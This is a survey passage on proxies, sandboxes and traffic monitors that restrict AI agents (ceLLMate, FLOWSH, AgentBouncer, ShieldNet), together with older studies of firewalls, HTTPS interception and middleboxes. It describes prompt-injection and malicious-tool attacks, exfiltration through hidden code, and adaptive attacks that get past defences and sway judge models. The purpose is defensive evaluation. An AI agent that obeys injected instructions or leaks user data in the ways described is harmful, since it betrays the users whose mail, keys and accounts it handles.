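The risk of storing tokens in a gateway depends on how many it holds. A gateway for one mail assistant holds a single Gmail token, which prompt injection could expose if it were kept in the agent's environment. Moving that token to the gateway is probably worthwhile if the user keeps the gateway's software up to date. A gateway that holds tokens for thousands of employees may attract attackers who would ignore a single mailbox. A company can limit the damage from a breach by giving each department or sensitive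 service its own gateway, but it then has more gateways to maintain.

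## Controlled experiments on network controls for agents

A proxy that restricts an agent has to work out what each request does, refuse the ones the user has not allowed, and still let the agent finish its work. Four research teams have built and tested systems that do some or all of this. All four inspect the agent's network requests, but they also run on the agent's machine or in its browser, where they can get information that a separate device on the network path lacks.

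### Rules for a browser agent's requests

A browser agent uses a website as a person does, by clicking and typing in a session where the user is already logged in. Rules about clicks are hard to write, because a click on the same point of the screen can open a message one moment and delete it the next. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies rules to the HTTP requests that the clicks produce. It is a Chrome extension that checks requests inside the browser, so it doesn't need to intercept TLS.

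The extension looks up what a request means in an agent sitemap, a list that maps requests to actions on the site. Each entry contains the request's method, a pattern for its address, and a name and description of the action. In the example for Amazon, a POST request to a certain checkout address means "PlaceOrder". A rule can allow an action, deny it or allow it on a condition, such as a total of at most $50. The order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it until the agent places the order. A proxy would have to find the total in one of the shop's earlier replies. The extension can also count orders, since an agent could otherwise get around the limit by placing two orders of $49.

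Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write and maintain its sitemap, much as they maintain documentation for programmers. A trusted third party could do it instead, as volunteers do for the lists that ad blockers use. Meng and colleagues mapped 51 operations by hand for the code host GitLab, starting from its public source code, which links each request address to the function that handles it. Somebody has to revise a sitemap whenever the site adds or changes an operation. If an entry is missing or wrong, the user may have no more protection than before.

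If a service's operator won't help, a third party would have to maintain the sitemap, working from documentation and observed traffic because it lacks the source code. This is easier for the mail assistant than for a browser agent on Gmail's website, because the assistant uses the Gmail API, whose operations Google publishes.

The security test used two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. To simulate an agent under an attacker's complete control, Meng and colleagues wrote 12 scripts to carry out the attacker's goals directly, such as deleting a project or creating an access token. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This was a harder test than the prompt injections in the benchmark they started from, which succeeded in fewer than 17% of attempts against every model they tried.

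All 12 goals required an action that the rules for the task already prohibited. The test therefore shows that the extension enforces a correct sitemap, but not how often a sitemap would be wrong. It also excludes attacks that misuse a permitted action, such as posting a harmful comment when the task allows comments. The draft with the wrong bank account number is one such attack.

In ceLLMate, a language model chooses the rules for each task from a prepared list, and the user confirms the choice. The model reads only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, so text on a web page cannot influence its choice. Meng and colleagues tested three models on 209 tasks from retail, travel and code-hosting sites. The models chose exactly the right rules for 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. Filling in a value, such as a spending limit, was harder. On 32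 retail tasks that needed one, the models got both the rules and the values right in 26 to 31 cases.

ceLLMate's checks add little time. A series of 11 page visits took 13.9 seconds without the extension, 14.9 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.0 seconds with 300 entries (15% longer). ceLLMate does not cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates, often with site-specific message formats.

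### Tracking what the agent has read

ceLLMate applies the same rules whatever the agent has read. FLOWSH, the labelled system by Kim and colleagues, takes that into account. It controls an agent's shell, the command line through which the agent runs programs, and handles each command as follows:

1. The command runs in a sandbox whose only route to the network is a local proxy. It starts with the label of everything already in the agent's context.
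2. A monitor in the core of the operating system records every file the command opens. FLOWSH adds the restrictions on those files to the command's label.
3. Before the proxy forwards a request, it compares the label with the destination. It sends the request if the agent and the command have read only trusted data, or if the destination is entitled to all the data they have read. Otherwise it holds the request back, because nobody can recall a request once a server has received it.
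4. FLOWSH keeps changes to files in a separate layer until the command ends. It then applies them if the rules allow, or asks the user.

FLOWSH stores the labels with the files, so a secret that the agent copies into a new file today is still restricted next week.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH on 17 office tasks, such as answering questions from email and scheduling meetings, and on the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They built 19 attack cases from the office tasks by planting text in emails, web pages and other sources. Once the planted text reached the model, they let the attacker dictate everything the model produced, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. They ran each task three times.

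They also compared two ways of handling actions that FLOWSH cannot show to be safe. In one, a simulated perfect approver rejected every action that the attack had influenced and accepted all others. In the other, no approver was available, and FLOWSH blocked the action. The permissive sandbox in the comparison allowed everything when it had no approver.

| Measure | Permissive sandbox | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|
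| Office tasks completed, perfect approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, perfect approver | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Office tasks completed, no approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approver | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| Successful attacks, no approver | 51 of 51 runs | 0 of 40 runs |

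With the perfect approver, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer approval requests on office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. Because the approver never made a mistake, no attack succeeded against either FLOWSH or the permissive sandbox. These results therefore measure how often a system interrupts the user, and provide little evidence about security when a real person approves requests. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. In 39 of 45 attack runs, FLOWSH's first request concerned the attack itself, so a user would not have clicked through harmless requests first. Whether people would then make better decisions is untested.

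The runs without an approver are the real security test. Even if the 40 runs were independent, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and they were not fully independent because they repeated the same 19 cases. A better reason for confidence is that fixed rules made the decisions, and those rules hold whatever text an attacker writes, as long as the labels are right. But FLOWSH gives everything from a web host the same label, so on GitHub it can't distinguish the owner's files from a stranger's comment.

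Most of the lost work was in tasks that combined untrusted with confidential data. Without an approver, FLOWSH completed only 6 of these 27 runs, compared with all 18 runs that used only trusted data. A mailbox contains both untrusted and confidential data, because its contents are private and anyone can send mail to it. If the mail assistant also had to look things up on the web after reading mail, many of its tasks would fall into this group.

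*APPA* (2026), another experiment with information-flow labels, suggests that an agent's ability to recover from a refusal matters as much as the refusal itself. No attack succeeded in its tests. The researchers also removed, one at a time, two features that help the agent continue after a block. The agent completed only 35.0% of the tasks in a workplace benchmark without one feature and 56.5% without the other. A proxy that returns only "forbidden" doesn't give the agent this kind of help.

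Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer with FLOWSH than with the permissive sandbox. FLOWSH ends every background program when a command finishes, which caused 21 of its 86 failures on Terminal-Bench with the perfect approver. The office tasks ran against mock services that Kim and colleagues built, so the results don't cover unexpected behavior from a real mail provider.

### Judging the effects of a coding agent's commands

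A coding agent may install packages, run tests and execute code that nobody has read. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a code change is well formed but also deletes a system file containing password data. The tool's description, its output and the agent's conversation all look normal. A network proxy would not detect the deletion either, because it happens entirely on the machine.

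AgentBouncer monitors system calls, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. The operating system pauses each relevant call until AgentBouncer allows or blocks it. A list of 60 general permissions is enough to decide nearly all of them. For the rest, AgentBouncer queries a language model, which receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for it. The model judges whether the action is necessary and whether it is safe. It must be more confident that an action is safe if the action appears less necessary. AgentBouncer made about 28,000 decisions per task and queried the model for fewer than eight of them, because it also reuses the model's earlier answers.

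System calls reveal little about network traffic. Downloading a package and sending stolen data to an attacker both appear as a connection to an IP address on port 443. AgentBouncer therefore blocks all outside connections except those through its own proxy. The proxy decrypts each web request and passes the method, the full URL and the body to the same decision process.

Joos and Pradel created 340 attacks by combining 85 attack goals with four ways of introducing an attack: text in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script, and code hidden in the repository. During each attack, the agent was also working on a real software issue from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% without a defence to 10.59% (36 of 340). In separate runs without attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of the issues with AgentBouncer and 71.47%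 without it.

AgentBouncer wrongly denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed as a result. Programs often cope when the system refuses a single file. For instance, the command that lists a directory shows a user's ID number if it can't look up the name. Programs have less room to recover when a proxy refuses a whole web request. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to a task that otherwise took about a minute.

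The other defences in the comparison either missed many more attacks or prevented the agent from working. A safety model that classified each tool call reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 11.47%, but the agent then solved only 1.18% of the issues. Another defence, AgentSentinel, monitors what programs do and stops them only after they have acted. Under AgentSentinel, 33.82% of attacks succeeded, and in 24 of these the program had already done all the damage before it was stopped.

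It is unclear how much the network proxy contributed to AgentBouncer's result, because Joos and Pradel did not test AgentBouncer without it. They did test it without the language model, and no attack succeeded, but the share of solved issues fell to 8.24%. Using a different model gave similar protection. The nearest evidence on the proxy is a comparison on 100 attacks that used the network. AgentSentinel, which can't read the web address or the body of a request, classified the connection to the attacker as safe in 32 of them, while AgentBouncer did so in 2. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the proxy's effect.

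One attack shows more directly what the proxy adds. A hidden program tried to read a configuration file and post its contents to an outside server. The language model allowed the read in three of the attack's four versions, since programs often read such files for good reasons. It refused the post in all four because the request included both the file's contents and their destination.

Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that don't look harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others exploited gaps in the information given to the judging model. In 5 of 20 attempts, an attack added malicious code to a file that runs whenever the user opens a command line. AgentBouncer shows the model which file a program is trying to write to, but not the content to be written. Attacks introduced through the task description, which the model reads, succeeded twice as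 often as the rest (14.12% against 7.06%). An attacker who can influence what the model reads can therefore affect its decisions to some extent.

### Detecting malicious tools from their traffic

ShieldNet, by Yuan and colleagues, relies on network traffic more than the other three systems, and it raises an alarm instead of refusing requests. It looks for third-party tools that contain hidden malicious code. In one test case, a tool returned the correct time in another city but also copied the configuration of a network device. GPT-4.1, given a record of the traffic, classified the run as harmless because the user had asked for the time and received it. ShieldNet detected the attack from dozens of exchanges with the device that the request for the time didn't explain.

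ShieldNet records the packets that leave and enter the agent's machine, and a local proxy decrypts the web requests. Software turns both into a chronological list of events. A small language model, trained on examples, then labels the list as harmless or as a particular type of attack.

To build the test, Yuan and colleagues took 139 real MCP servers with 1,226 tools and inserted 29 attacks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. After discarding attacks that did not run properly, they had 25,980 combinations of server, tool and attack, including 1,224 harmless ones. They trained the detector on 30 servers and tested it on the other 109. They also varied the addresses the attacks contacted so that the detector couldn't memorise them.

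The table shows how well different detectors identified malicious tools. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found.

| Detector | What it examines | F1 | Harmless tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three MCP scanners | Tool descriptions and other metadata | 0.000–0.028 | 0–4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 | What goes into and comes out of the tool | 0.026–0.050 | 1.2–2.1% |
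| Safe-NID, an intrusion detector | Traffic | 0.974 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Traffic | 0.886 | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Traffic | 0.897 | 26.5% |
| ShieldNet | Traffic | 0.998 | 2.2% |

The scanners and the models that read tool text found almost nothing, because the test was designed so that the hidden code changes neither the tool's description nor its output. The two large models flagged over a quarter of harmless tools, mostly because they misclassified routine messages between machines on a local network as a search for targets. ShieldNet had learned in training what an agent's normal traffic looks like. It also recognised three types of attack absent from its training, with F1 scores between 0.949 and 0.982.

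Safe-NID scored an F1 of 0.974 in this test even though it flagged every tool, which makes it useless. F1 is misleading here because about 95% of the test cases are malicious, so a detector that flags everything is right 95% of the time. In practice, malicious runs are presumably rare, so most alarms may be false, as in the earlier example of a classifier for encrypted traffic.

Yuan and colleagues report that ShieldNet flags 0.8% of harmless runs when it judges each run separately. If an organisation's agents make 100,000 tool runs and 100 of them contain an attack, ShieldNet would raise about 799 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless runs. Even if it also caught all 100 attacks, only 11% of its 899 alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

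A security team could review 799 false alarms if the 100,000 runs took a year, but probably not if they took a day. If a proxy instead blocked every flagged run automatically, it would stop eight harmless runs for each attack. The false alarms are concentrated in tools that normally exchange data with outside services, such as those that post to social media, so users of these tools would see them repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a list of expected destinations for each server, which would combine the detector with an ordinary allowlist.

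ShieldNet can also analyse traffic while a tool is running, but its alarm then comes an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack has finished, and it flags 2.9% of harmless runs. With a shorter window of events, the delay falls to 0.4 seconds but the false alarm rate rises to 16.5%. An alarm a few seconds after the attack may still give someone time to cancel a stolen key, but the attacker already has the data.

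Decryption made a large difference. When Yuan and colleagues removed the decrypted requests, the system flagged 89.7% of harmless tools because it could not distinguish the agent's ordinary encrypted calls to its model from theft over an encrypted connection.

ShieldNet makes a normal interaction take about 21% longer. It covers only tools that run on the monitored machine. If an MCP server runs on its supplier's computers, any malicious traffic starts there and never reaches ShieldNet. In the test, the hidden code ran every time the agent used the tool. Code that waits a week, or leaks data a little at a time, could be much harder to detect, and Yuan and colleagues leave such code to future work.

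### What a separate proxy would lose

The four success rates can't be ranked because the agents, the attacks and the definitions of success all differ. But each system uses information that a separate proxy on the agent's route to the internet would not have.

| System | What it takes from network requests | What it takes from the agent's machine or browser | What a separate proxy would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
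| ceLLMate | The action on the website | Values shown on the page | Values that appear only in the browser |
| FLOWSH | The destination | The files a command has opened, and their labels | Whether the agent has read a confidential file |
| AgentBouncer | The full address and body | System calls, the tool call and the agent's stated reason | Damage to local files, and the purpose of a request |
| ShieldNet | Decrypted requests and replies | Packets on the local network | Searches for other machines nearby |

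FLOWSH is the clearest example of using the two kinds of information together. Its proxy checks only a request's destination, as an ordinary destination filter does. FLOWSH improves on a fixed allowlist because it also tracks which files the command has opened.

A network control can still be enough when the harm lies in reaching a forbidden destination. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes attacks that trick an agent inside a company's network into contacting internal systems. A rule that allows only approved destinations can stop these attacks even after the attacker controls the model. The paper describes a smaller role for network controls against attacks that stay within the application, such as a harmful database command.

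A proxy needs less information from the machine to control the mail assistant than to control a coding agent, as long as the assistant can only search, read and draft. The proxy can recognise requests for these actions by their combination of method and path, and refuse all others without a record of which files the assistant has opened. Information from the machine becomes useful if the assistant can also contact other sites, because the proxy has to determine whether a request might contain private mail. The user can provide that information only if they control the machine. The user of a hosted assistant, for example, can't install a file monitor on the provider's servers.

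### Adaptive attackers and everyday use

A fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. Many of the defences had originally been published with attack success rates near zero. When the attackers adapted their methods to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. These defences mostly filter text or strengthen the model, so the result does not apply directly to a proxy with fixed rules.

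*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) gives an example of how quickly a benchmark can become outdated. The paper tested 935 known attacks against agents with several defences, and at most 0.7% succeeded. Even the agent with no added defence resisted nearly all of them. A new class of attack, which falsifies data instead of giving the agent instructions, succeeded in 22% to 50% of attempts against every defence except the strictest form of data tracking.

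Of the four systems, ceLLMate and FLOWSH are better protected against adaptive attackers. Their tests assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, so cleverer prompt injection would gain nothing. An adaptive attacker would have to find a request described wrongly in the sitemap or a file with the wrong label, and neither study searched for such errors systematically. AgentBouncer and ShieldNet are more exposed because they rely on language models for difficult decisions. An attacker could try many variations until the model accepted one, and neither study tested this.

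Another advantage of fixed rules, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), is that people can check the rules and the software that enforces them against a specification, as well as test them on known attacks. The mail assistant's rule is simple enough for an auditor to go through Google's list of Gmail operations and confirm that the proxy refuses each one that sends or deletes.

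Good results for a research prototype are also weak evidence about the products people use. Pirch and colleagues attacked four existing agents, and none withstood every attack. OpenClaw failed against all of the attacks, although it had a documented threat model and some rule enforcement. It did not use a sandbox by default. Attackers could make all four agents send messages to outsiders without permission, which is what the mail assistant's user most wants to prevent.

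The experiments also did not test whether a proxy keeps working as the service adds operations, the agent's software changes and users ask for exceptions, as happens in real use. Each of the four studies tested its system at one point in time, with rules or training data that the researchers had just prepared. None measured how many requests a control wrongly allows or blocks after a year of such changes.

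## Measurements of firewalls and traffic-inspection devices in use

Companies have run firewalls and intercepting proxies for decades, so researchers have been able to study them in everyday use. The main studies appeared between 2004 and 2018 and concern people and ordinary programs, not AI agents. They measured how common the devices were, what mistakes their makers and administrators made, and what the devices broke. None of them counted the attacks that the devices stopped, so they provide little evidence of the devices' benefits. Counting those attacks would require similar networks with and without the device, and a way to detect attacks on both.

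### How often devices intercepted web traffic

An intercepting proxy reads a browser's request and forwards it over its own TLS connection. A website can often detect this because the request still names the browser in a header, but the first message of the TLS handshake comes from the proxy's software. That message lists the encryption methods and optional features the sender supports, and these lists differ between browsers and proxies.

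In *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017) looked for mismatches between the browser named in a connection and the connection's TLS handshake. For example, no major browser had ever supported the TLS feature Heartbeat, so a connection labelled as Firefox that offered it must have passed through other software. The method misses any proxy that copies the browser's list of TLS features.

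"The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception" examined 7.75 billion handshakes at three places: the servers that Firefox contacts for updates, a group of popular shopping sites, and the hosting company Cloudflare. It graded each intercepted connection from A to F and compared that grade with the one the browser would have earned by itself. An F means an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt the connection.

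| Where and when | Connections intercepted | Of these, less secure | Of these, graded F | Of these, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers, February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites, August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, US networks, May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of less secure connections (97%, 32% and 54%), but its detailed breakdown by grade adds up to the figures in the table. Multiplying the table's first two columns gives the share of all connections that interception weakened, which was about 2.6% for the Firefox servers, 1.6% for the shopping sites and 4.9% for Cloudflare.

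The interception rates were more than ten times as high as earlier estimates of 0.2% and 0.4%. The Cloudflare rate is the least certain because automated programs often give a false browser name, which looks like interception. The raw Cloudflare rate was 31%. Durumeric and colleagues removed suspicious traffic and kept only large US networks that mainly serve end users, but they warn that abuse may still inflate the result.

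On the shopping sites, antivirus programs on people's own computers accounted for 58% of the intercepted connections that matched a known product, and corporate proxies accounted for 35%. The network devices did more harm to security. Among connections whose headers revealed a proxy, 62.3% were less secure than the browser alone would have made them, and 58.1% received a grade of F.

These grades describe opportunities for an attacker. Durumeric and colleagues did not measure how often attackers exploited weak connections, or how much malware the same devices blocked. They also used modern browsers as the standard, but an agent usually connects through a software library. They cite research by Georgiev and colleagues that found serious faults in how non-browser programs, including software from Amazon and PayPal, check certificates. A well-maintained proxy could make such a program's connections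 safer, as some proxies did for people with old browsers.

More recent work confirms that interception continues but doesn't provide rates to replace these. In 2019 Cloudflare released two tools for tracking it, which Fisher and Valenta describe in *Monsters in the Middleboxes*. In *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic at a US university from September 2020 to August 2021. They compared each certificate's issuer with public records for the same website and found 80 organisations that issued substitute certificates. Security and network companies such as Zscaler and Fortinet accounted for about 95% of the intercepted connections. The study looked for interception only to set it aside and gives no overall rate.

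### Flaws in inspection appliances

A machine behind an intercepting proxy has to rely on the proxy to check the real server's certificate, as the US government alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* (US-CERT) points out.

Many products did this check badly. Durumeric and colleagues tested twelve corporate products with their default settings. Eleven made connections less secure, and five had faults severe enough to receive an F grade. When the researchers reported the faults, many manufacturers did not reply, and several said customers were responsible for configuring the products securely.

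*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) tested 13 products in more depth, again with default settings. Four did not validate certificates at all, and one of these had an option to turn validation on that did not work. Three products shipped with the same signing key in every copy, so anyone who obtained a copy could impersonate any website to the product's other customers. Nine stored their signing key unencrypted, and on seven of those any program running on the device could read it.

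The proxy can also hide a problem from the software behind it. Four products accepted website certificates with 512-bit keys, which attackers can break easily, and issued their own certificates with strong 2,048-bit keys. The browser received only the strong key, so it could not detect the weak one.

The consequences could be worse if an agent's proxy also holds the service's key. Suppose the mail assistant's proxy adds the Gmail token to each approved request but does not validate Gmail's certificate. An attacker between the proxy and Google could pose as Gmail and collect both the token and the mail, even if the proxy correctly enforced its rules about sending and deleting.

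A newer laboratory test found somewhat better certificate checking. In *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone (2024) ran 49 tests on two proxies, Mitmproxy and Squid, and two antivirus products, all 2022 versions. Both proxies refused certificates that were self-signed, came from an unknown authority or were not yet valid. Most of the appliances that Waked and colleagues tested also run Squid, so either Squid had improved by 2022 or some manufacturers had configured it badly.

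The main weakness was accepting revoked certificates. A certificate authority revokes a certificate when, for instance, somebody has stolen its private key. Three of the four products accepted revoked certificates, and the fourth did too when the test website ran on different server software. Many ordinary TLS clients also don't check for revocation. The antivirus products often showed the user a warning in cases where the proxies refused the connection. A warning page is of little use to an agent that expects a reply from Gmail, so a proxy for agents should refuse the connection.

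### Errors in firewall rules

A firewall can work correctly and still have the wrong rules. In *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*, Wool (2009) examined the rules of 84 corporate firewalls, 54 made by Check Point and 30 by Cisco. Customers of an auditing company supplied the rules between 2003 and 2005. The study expanded Wool's 2004 study, which covered 37 Check Point rule sets and 12 kinds of error.

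Because an outsider can't know what each company meant to allow, Wool looked for 36 kinds of clear violation of common security guidelines and counted each kind at most once per firewall. The median was 14 kinds of error on the Check Point firewalls and 6 on the Cisco ones. Outsiders could reach Microsoft's file-sharing services, a common route for worms at the time, through 42% of the firewalls. More than 60% had a rule that let some machines use any service at any address. More than 80% let over 256 addresses send mail directly to the outside instead of through the company's mail server. That last gap could let an agent with a broad mail token send mail past a web proxy.

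Firewalls with more complicated rules had more errors. For Check Point products, Wool defined complexity as follows:

complexity = (rules × interfaces) + objects

An interface is one of the firewall's network connections, and an object is a named machine, network or group that the rules refer to. Cisco's products are configured differently, so there the measure was the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50. Across both makes, the best-fitting line was:

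kinds of error ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

This predicts 6 kinds of error at a complexity of 100, 14 at 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Hardly any of the complex rule sets were well configured. *Provably Secure Networks* quotes a stronger conclusion from the 2004 study, "that there are no good high-complexity rule sets".

The sample is a weak point, as Wool acknowledges. These companies were willing to buy auditing software, some apparently because their rules had already become unmanageable. Part of the correlation may also arise simply because a longer list of rules has more places for each kind of error to occur. Wool's recommendation to use several small firewalls instead of one large one seems sensible, but the study did not test whether splitting a firewall removes errors. It also did not count break-ins. Wool's claim that well-configured firewalls could easily have blocked worms such as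 Blaster is plausible, but it is inferred from the worms' success, not measured.

Better default settings seemed to help. In the 2004 study, firewalls running newer versions of the Check Point software had slightly fewer configuration errors, but not in the later study. Wool's explanation is that eight of the twelve errors in the first study depended on global settings, whose defaults the manufacturer had improved. The 36 errors in the second study all came from rules that administrators wrote themselves, which newer versions had not made easier to write.

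A gateway's rules for agents could become complicated in much the same way, though Wool's formula can't predict how many errors they would contain, because it was fitted to firewalls. If a company has 20 agents and its MCP servers offer 300 tools, there are 6,000 combinations of agent and tool to allow or refuse, before counting any conditions on the tools' arguments. But if each agent needs only five tools, 20 separate allowlists have 100 entries in total, and whoever is responsible for one agent has to understand only five.

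How the rules are written also matters. One of Wool's 36 errors was a firewall that let in traffic on more than 2,000 ports, usually because one rule allowed every port and a few earlier rules made exceptions. The equivalent for the mail assistant would be "allow every tool except the one for sending". That rule looked adequate while Gmail's MCP server had no tool for deleting mail, but it would have let the assistant discard messages as soon as Google added a tool for moving them to the Trash. An allowlist would have refused the new tool without the user having to do anything. This is a strong reason for gateways to refuse unlisted tools by default, since better defaults were the only improvement by manufacturers that had some effect in Wool's two studies.

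### Staff, costs and failures

*Making Middleboxes Someone Else's Problem* (Sherry, Hasan and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of the administrators of 57 company networks. The networks had about as many middleboxes as routers. Those with fewer than 1,000 machines averaged 10.2 middleboxes and 7.3 routers, while those with more than 100,000 machines averaged 1,946 middleboxes and 2,850 routers.

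Every very large network had spent more than a million dollars on middlebox hardware in five years, while the median small network had spent between $5,000 and $50,000. Even small networks with tens of middleboxes typically had 6 to 25 people managing them, though that figure probably overstates the staff needed for middleboxes because it appears to include all networking staff. The average network bought from 4.9 manufacturers, and this variety added to the work because each new device required more training.

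Sherry and colleagues also asked what most often caused the devices to fail. The table gives the share of administrators who named each cause.

| Device | Misconfiguration | Overload | Physical or electrical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | 67.3% | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Proxies | 63.2% | 15.7% | 21.1% |
| Intrusion detection and prevention | 54.5% | 11.4% | 34% |

The 67.3% is the share of administrators who estimated that misconfiguration was the most common cause of firewall failures, not the share of failures it caused. Their answers also don't show whether a failure blocked legitimate traffic or let forbidden traffic through. For a device that enforces permissions, letting forbidden traffic through is much more serious, and it is much easier to overlook because nobody complains.

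Most of the engineers in the survey spent between one and five hours a week on middlebox failures. The spending figures hardly apply to an agent gateway, which is software and needs no hardware of its own, but the staff time might. A company that gives each of 2,000 agents a sidecar has roughly as many middleboxes as the very large networks in the survey, although identical sidecars with centrally managed rules should take far less work than equipment from five manufacturers.

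Sherry and colleagues proposed sending a company's traffic to a cloud provider that would run the middleboxes. The provider would handle upgrades, overload and broken hardware, but the company would still have to decide what to allow. A hosted agent gateway divides the work the same way, so the customer still has to decide what to allow, a task Wool found companies doing badly.

### Devices that reject unfamiliar traffic

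Middleboxes can also make the protocols they inspect harder to change, a problem engineers call ossification. Protocol designers normally leave room for new versions and options, but they can no longer use it if a device's programmers tested it only on the traffic of their day and it rejects everything else.

TLS 1.3 is the best-documented case. Cloudflare turned it on for its customers' websites in 2016, but over a year later the major browsers still had not enabled it by default, for reasons that Sullivan explains in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*. *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) reported that TLS 1.3 caused additional connections to fail, about 1.5% in Firefox's measurements and 3.4% in Chrome's, but hardly any in Facebook's. A browser maker can't easily release an update that cuts off one connection in thirty, and it can't repair the middleboxes responsible,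 since they belong to other people and may be far away. The more recent *Investigating Middlebox Deployment and Characteristics in Dutch Autonomous Systems* (Ulukapi) found middleboxes affecting 4% of network paths, and nearly half of them were outside the Netherlands.

The designers got around the problem by making every TLS 1.3 handshake look like the resumption of an earlier session. Devices on the path expected to see the server's certificate, which TLS 1.3 encrypts, but older versions omit the certificate when a client resumes a session. To imitate a resumption, the designers put a meaningless value in a field that the new version no longer needed. Chrome and Firefox then enabled TLS 1.3 for all users. According to Cloudflare, TLS 1.3's share of connections to the company's websites rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% the following May.

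Sullivan also describes a preventive measure called GREASE, in which browsers add random, meaningless options to their first message. A correct device ignores these options. A device that rejects unknown options fails as soon as someone installs it, while its manufacturer still has a reason to fix it.

GREASE did not prevent the next problem, which was the size of messages. Post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, uses longer keys. In the common older method of agreeing on a session key, the client sends a 32-byte value. In ML-KEM-768, a post-quantum method, it sends 1,184 bytes, according to *Lessons Learned from Testing Millions of Servers for PQ Compatibility* (Ahmad, 2025). The client's first message may then not fit in one network packet. TLS had always allowed this message to span several packets, but it happened so rarely that many programs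 and devices were designed as if it never would.

Chrome began sending the longer message by default on desktop computers in April 2024, with version 124. Versa Networks reported in a support notice that connections failed if the pieces of the message reached its intercepting firewall in the wrong order. Until the company released a fix in March 2025, users could avoid the problem by turning off post-quantum encryption in the browser.

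Other devices seem to have let through traffic they should have blocked. *Webserver are Suddenly not Reachable Anymore*, by the distributor BOLL, collects manufacturers' notices about the change, including one from Fortinet about a web filter that was not blocking websites in Chrome. Dropped traffic annoys people until somebody repairs the device, but an administrator may not find out for months that a device is forwarding traffic it can't interpret and has stopped enforcing its rules.

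### Post-quantum deadlines and agent protocols

Most web clients now send the longer first message. Cloudflare found that the share of client traffic with post-quantum support grew from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. This growth must have exposed many faulty devices, but not all of them. In May 2026 Cloudflare (2026) extended its public testing tool to report servers that fail only when the first message arrives in pieces. Cloudflare names middleboxes and firewalls as the typical cause.

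According to Cloudflare's *The state of the post-quantum Internet*, the US National Security Agency aims to finish its switch to post-quantum cryptography before 2033, and the US government as a whole aims to finish by 2035.

The post-quantum switch involves both key agreement and authentication, which uses certificates and signatures to prove a server's identity. Ristic (2026), in *Effect of post-quantum algorithms on networking performance*, expects the new algorithms to change the size and speed of handshakes and the behaviour of middleboxes. Versa's fix for the longer first message came about eleven months after Chrome's change, so an organisation that starts testing shortly before its deadline may not get its devices repaired in time.

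An intercepting proxy needs more maintenance than a device that only forwards traffic, because it takes part in two TLS connections. If the mail assistant's software supports post-quantum encryption and the proxy does not, traffic between the proxy and Gmail still uses the older encryption, and the assistant's software cannot detect this. If Google stops accepting the older encryption, the connection will fail. The user then depends on the manufacturer to update the proxy, and some manufacturers stop updating their products. Waked and colleagues tested Microsoft's 2010 gateway with its updates installed and found that it supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0, which dates from 1999.

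Agent protocols change much faster than TLS. The MCP revision of July 2026 added headers and changed how a server requests missing details during a call. A gateway written for the previous version might refuse the new requests or forward them without understanding the new parts. Refusing is safer, and a proxy that rebuilds each request from known fields does this, but devices that refused unfamiliar traffic also made TLS hard to change. If many companies buy gateways that reject anything new, MCP's maintainers may have to disguise future versions or delay them. One user's proxy has no such influence. Browser makers worked around faulty devices because a noticeable share of their users were behind them, but Google has no reason to adapt Gmail to the mail assistant's proxy.

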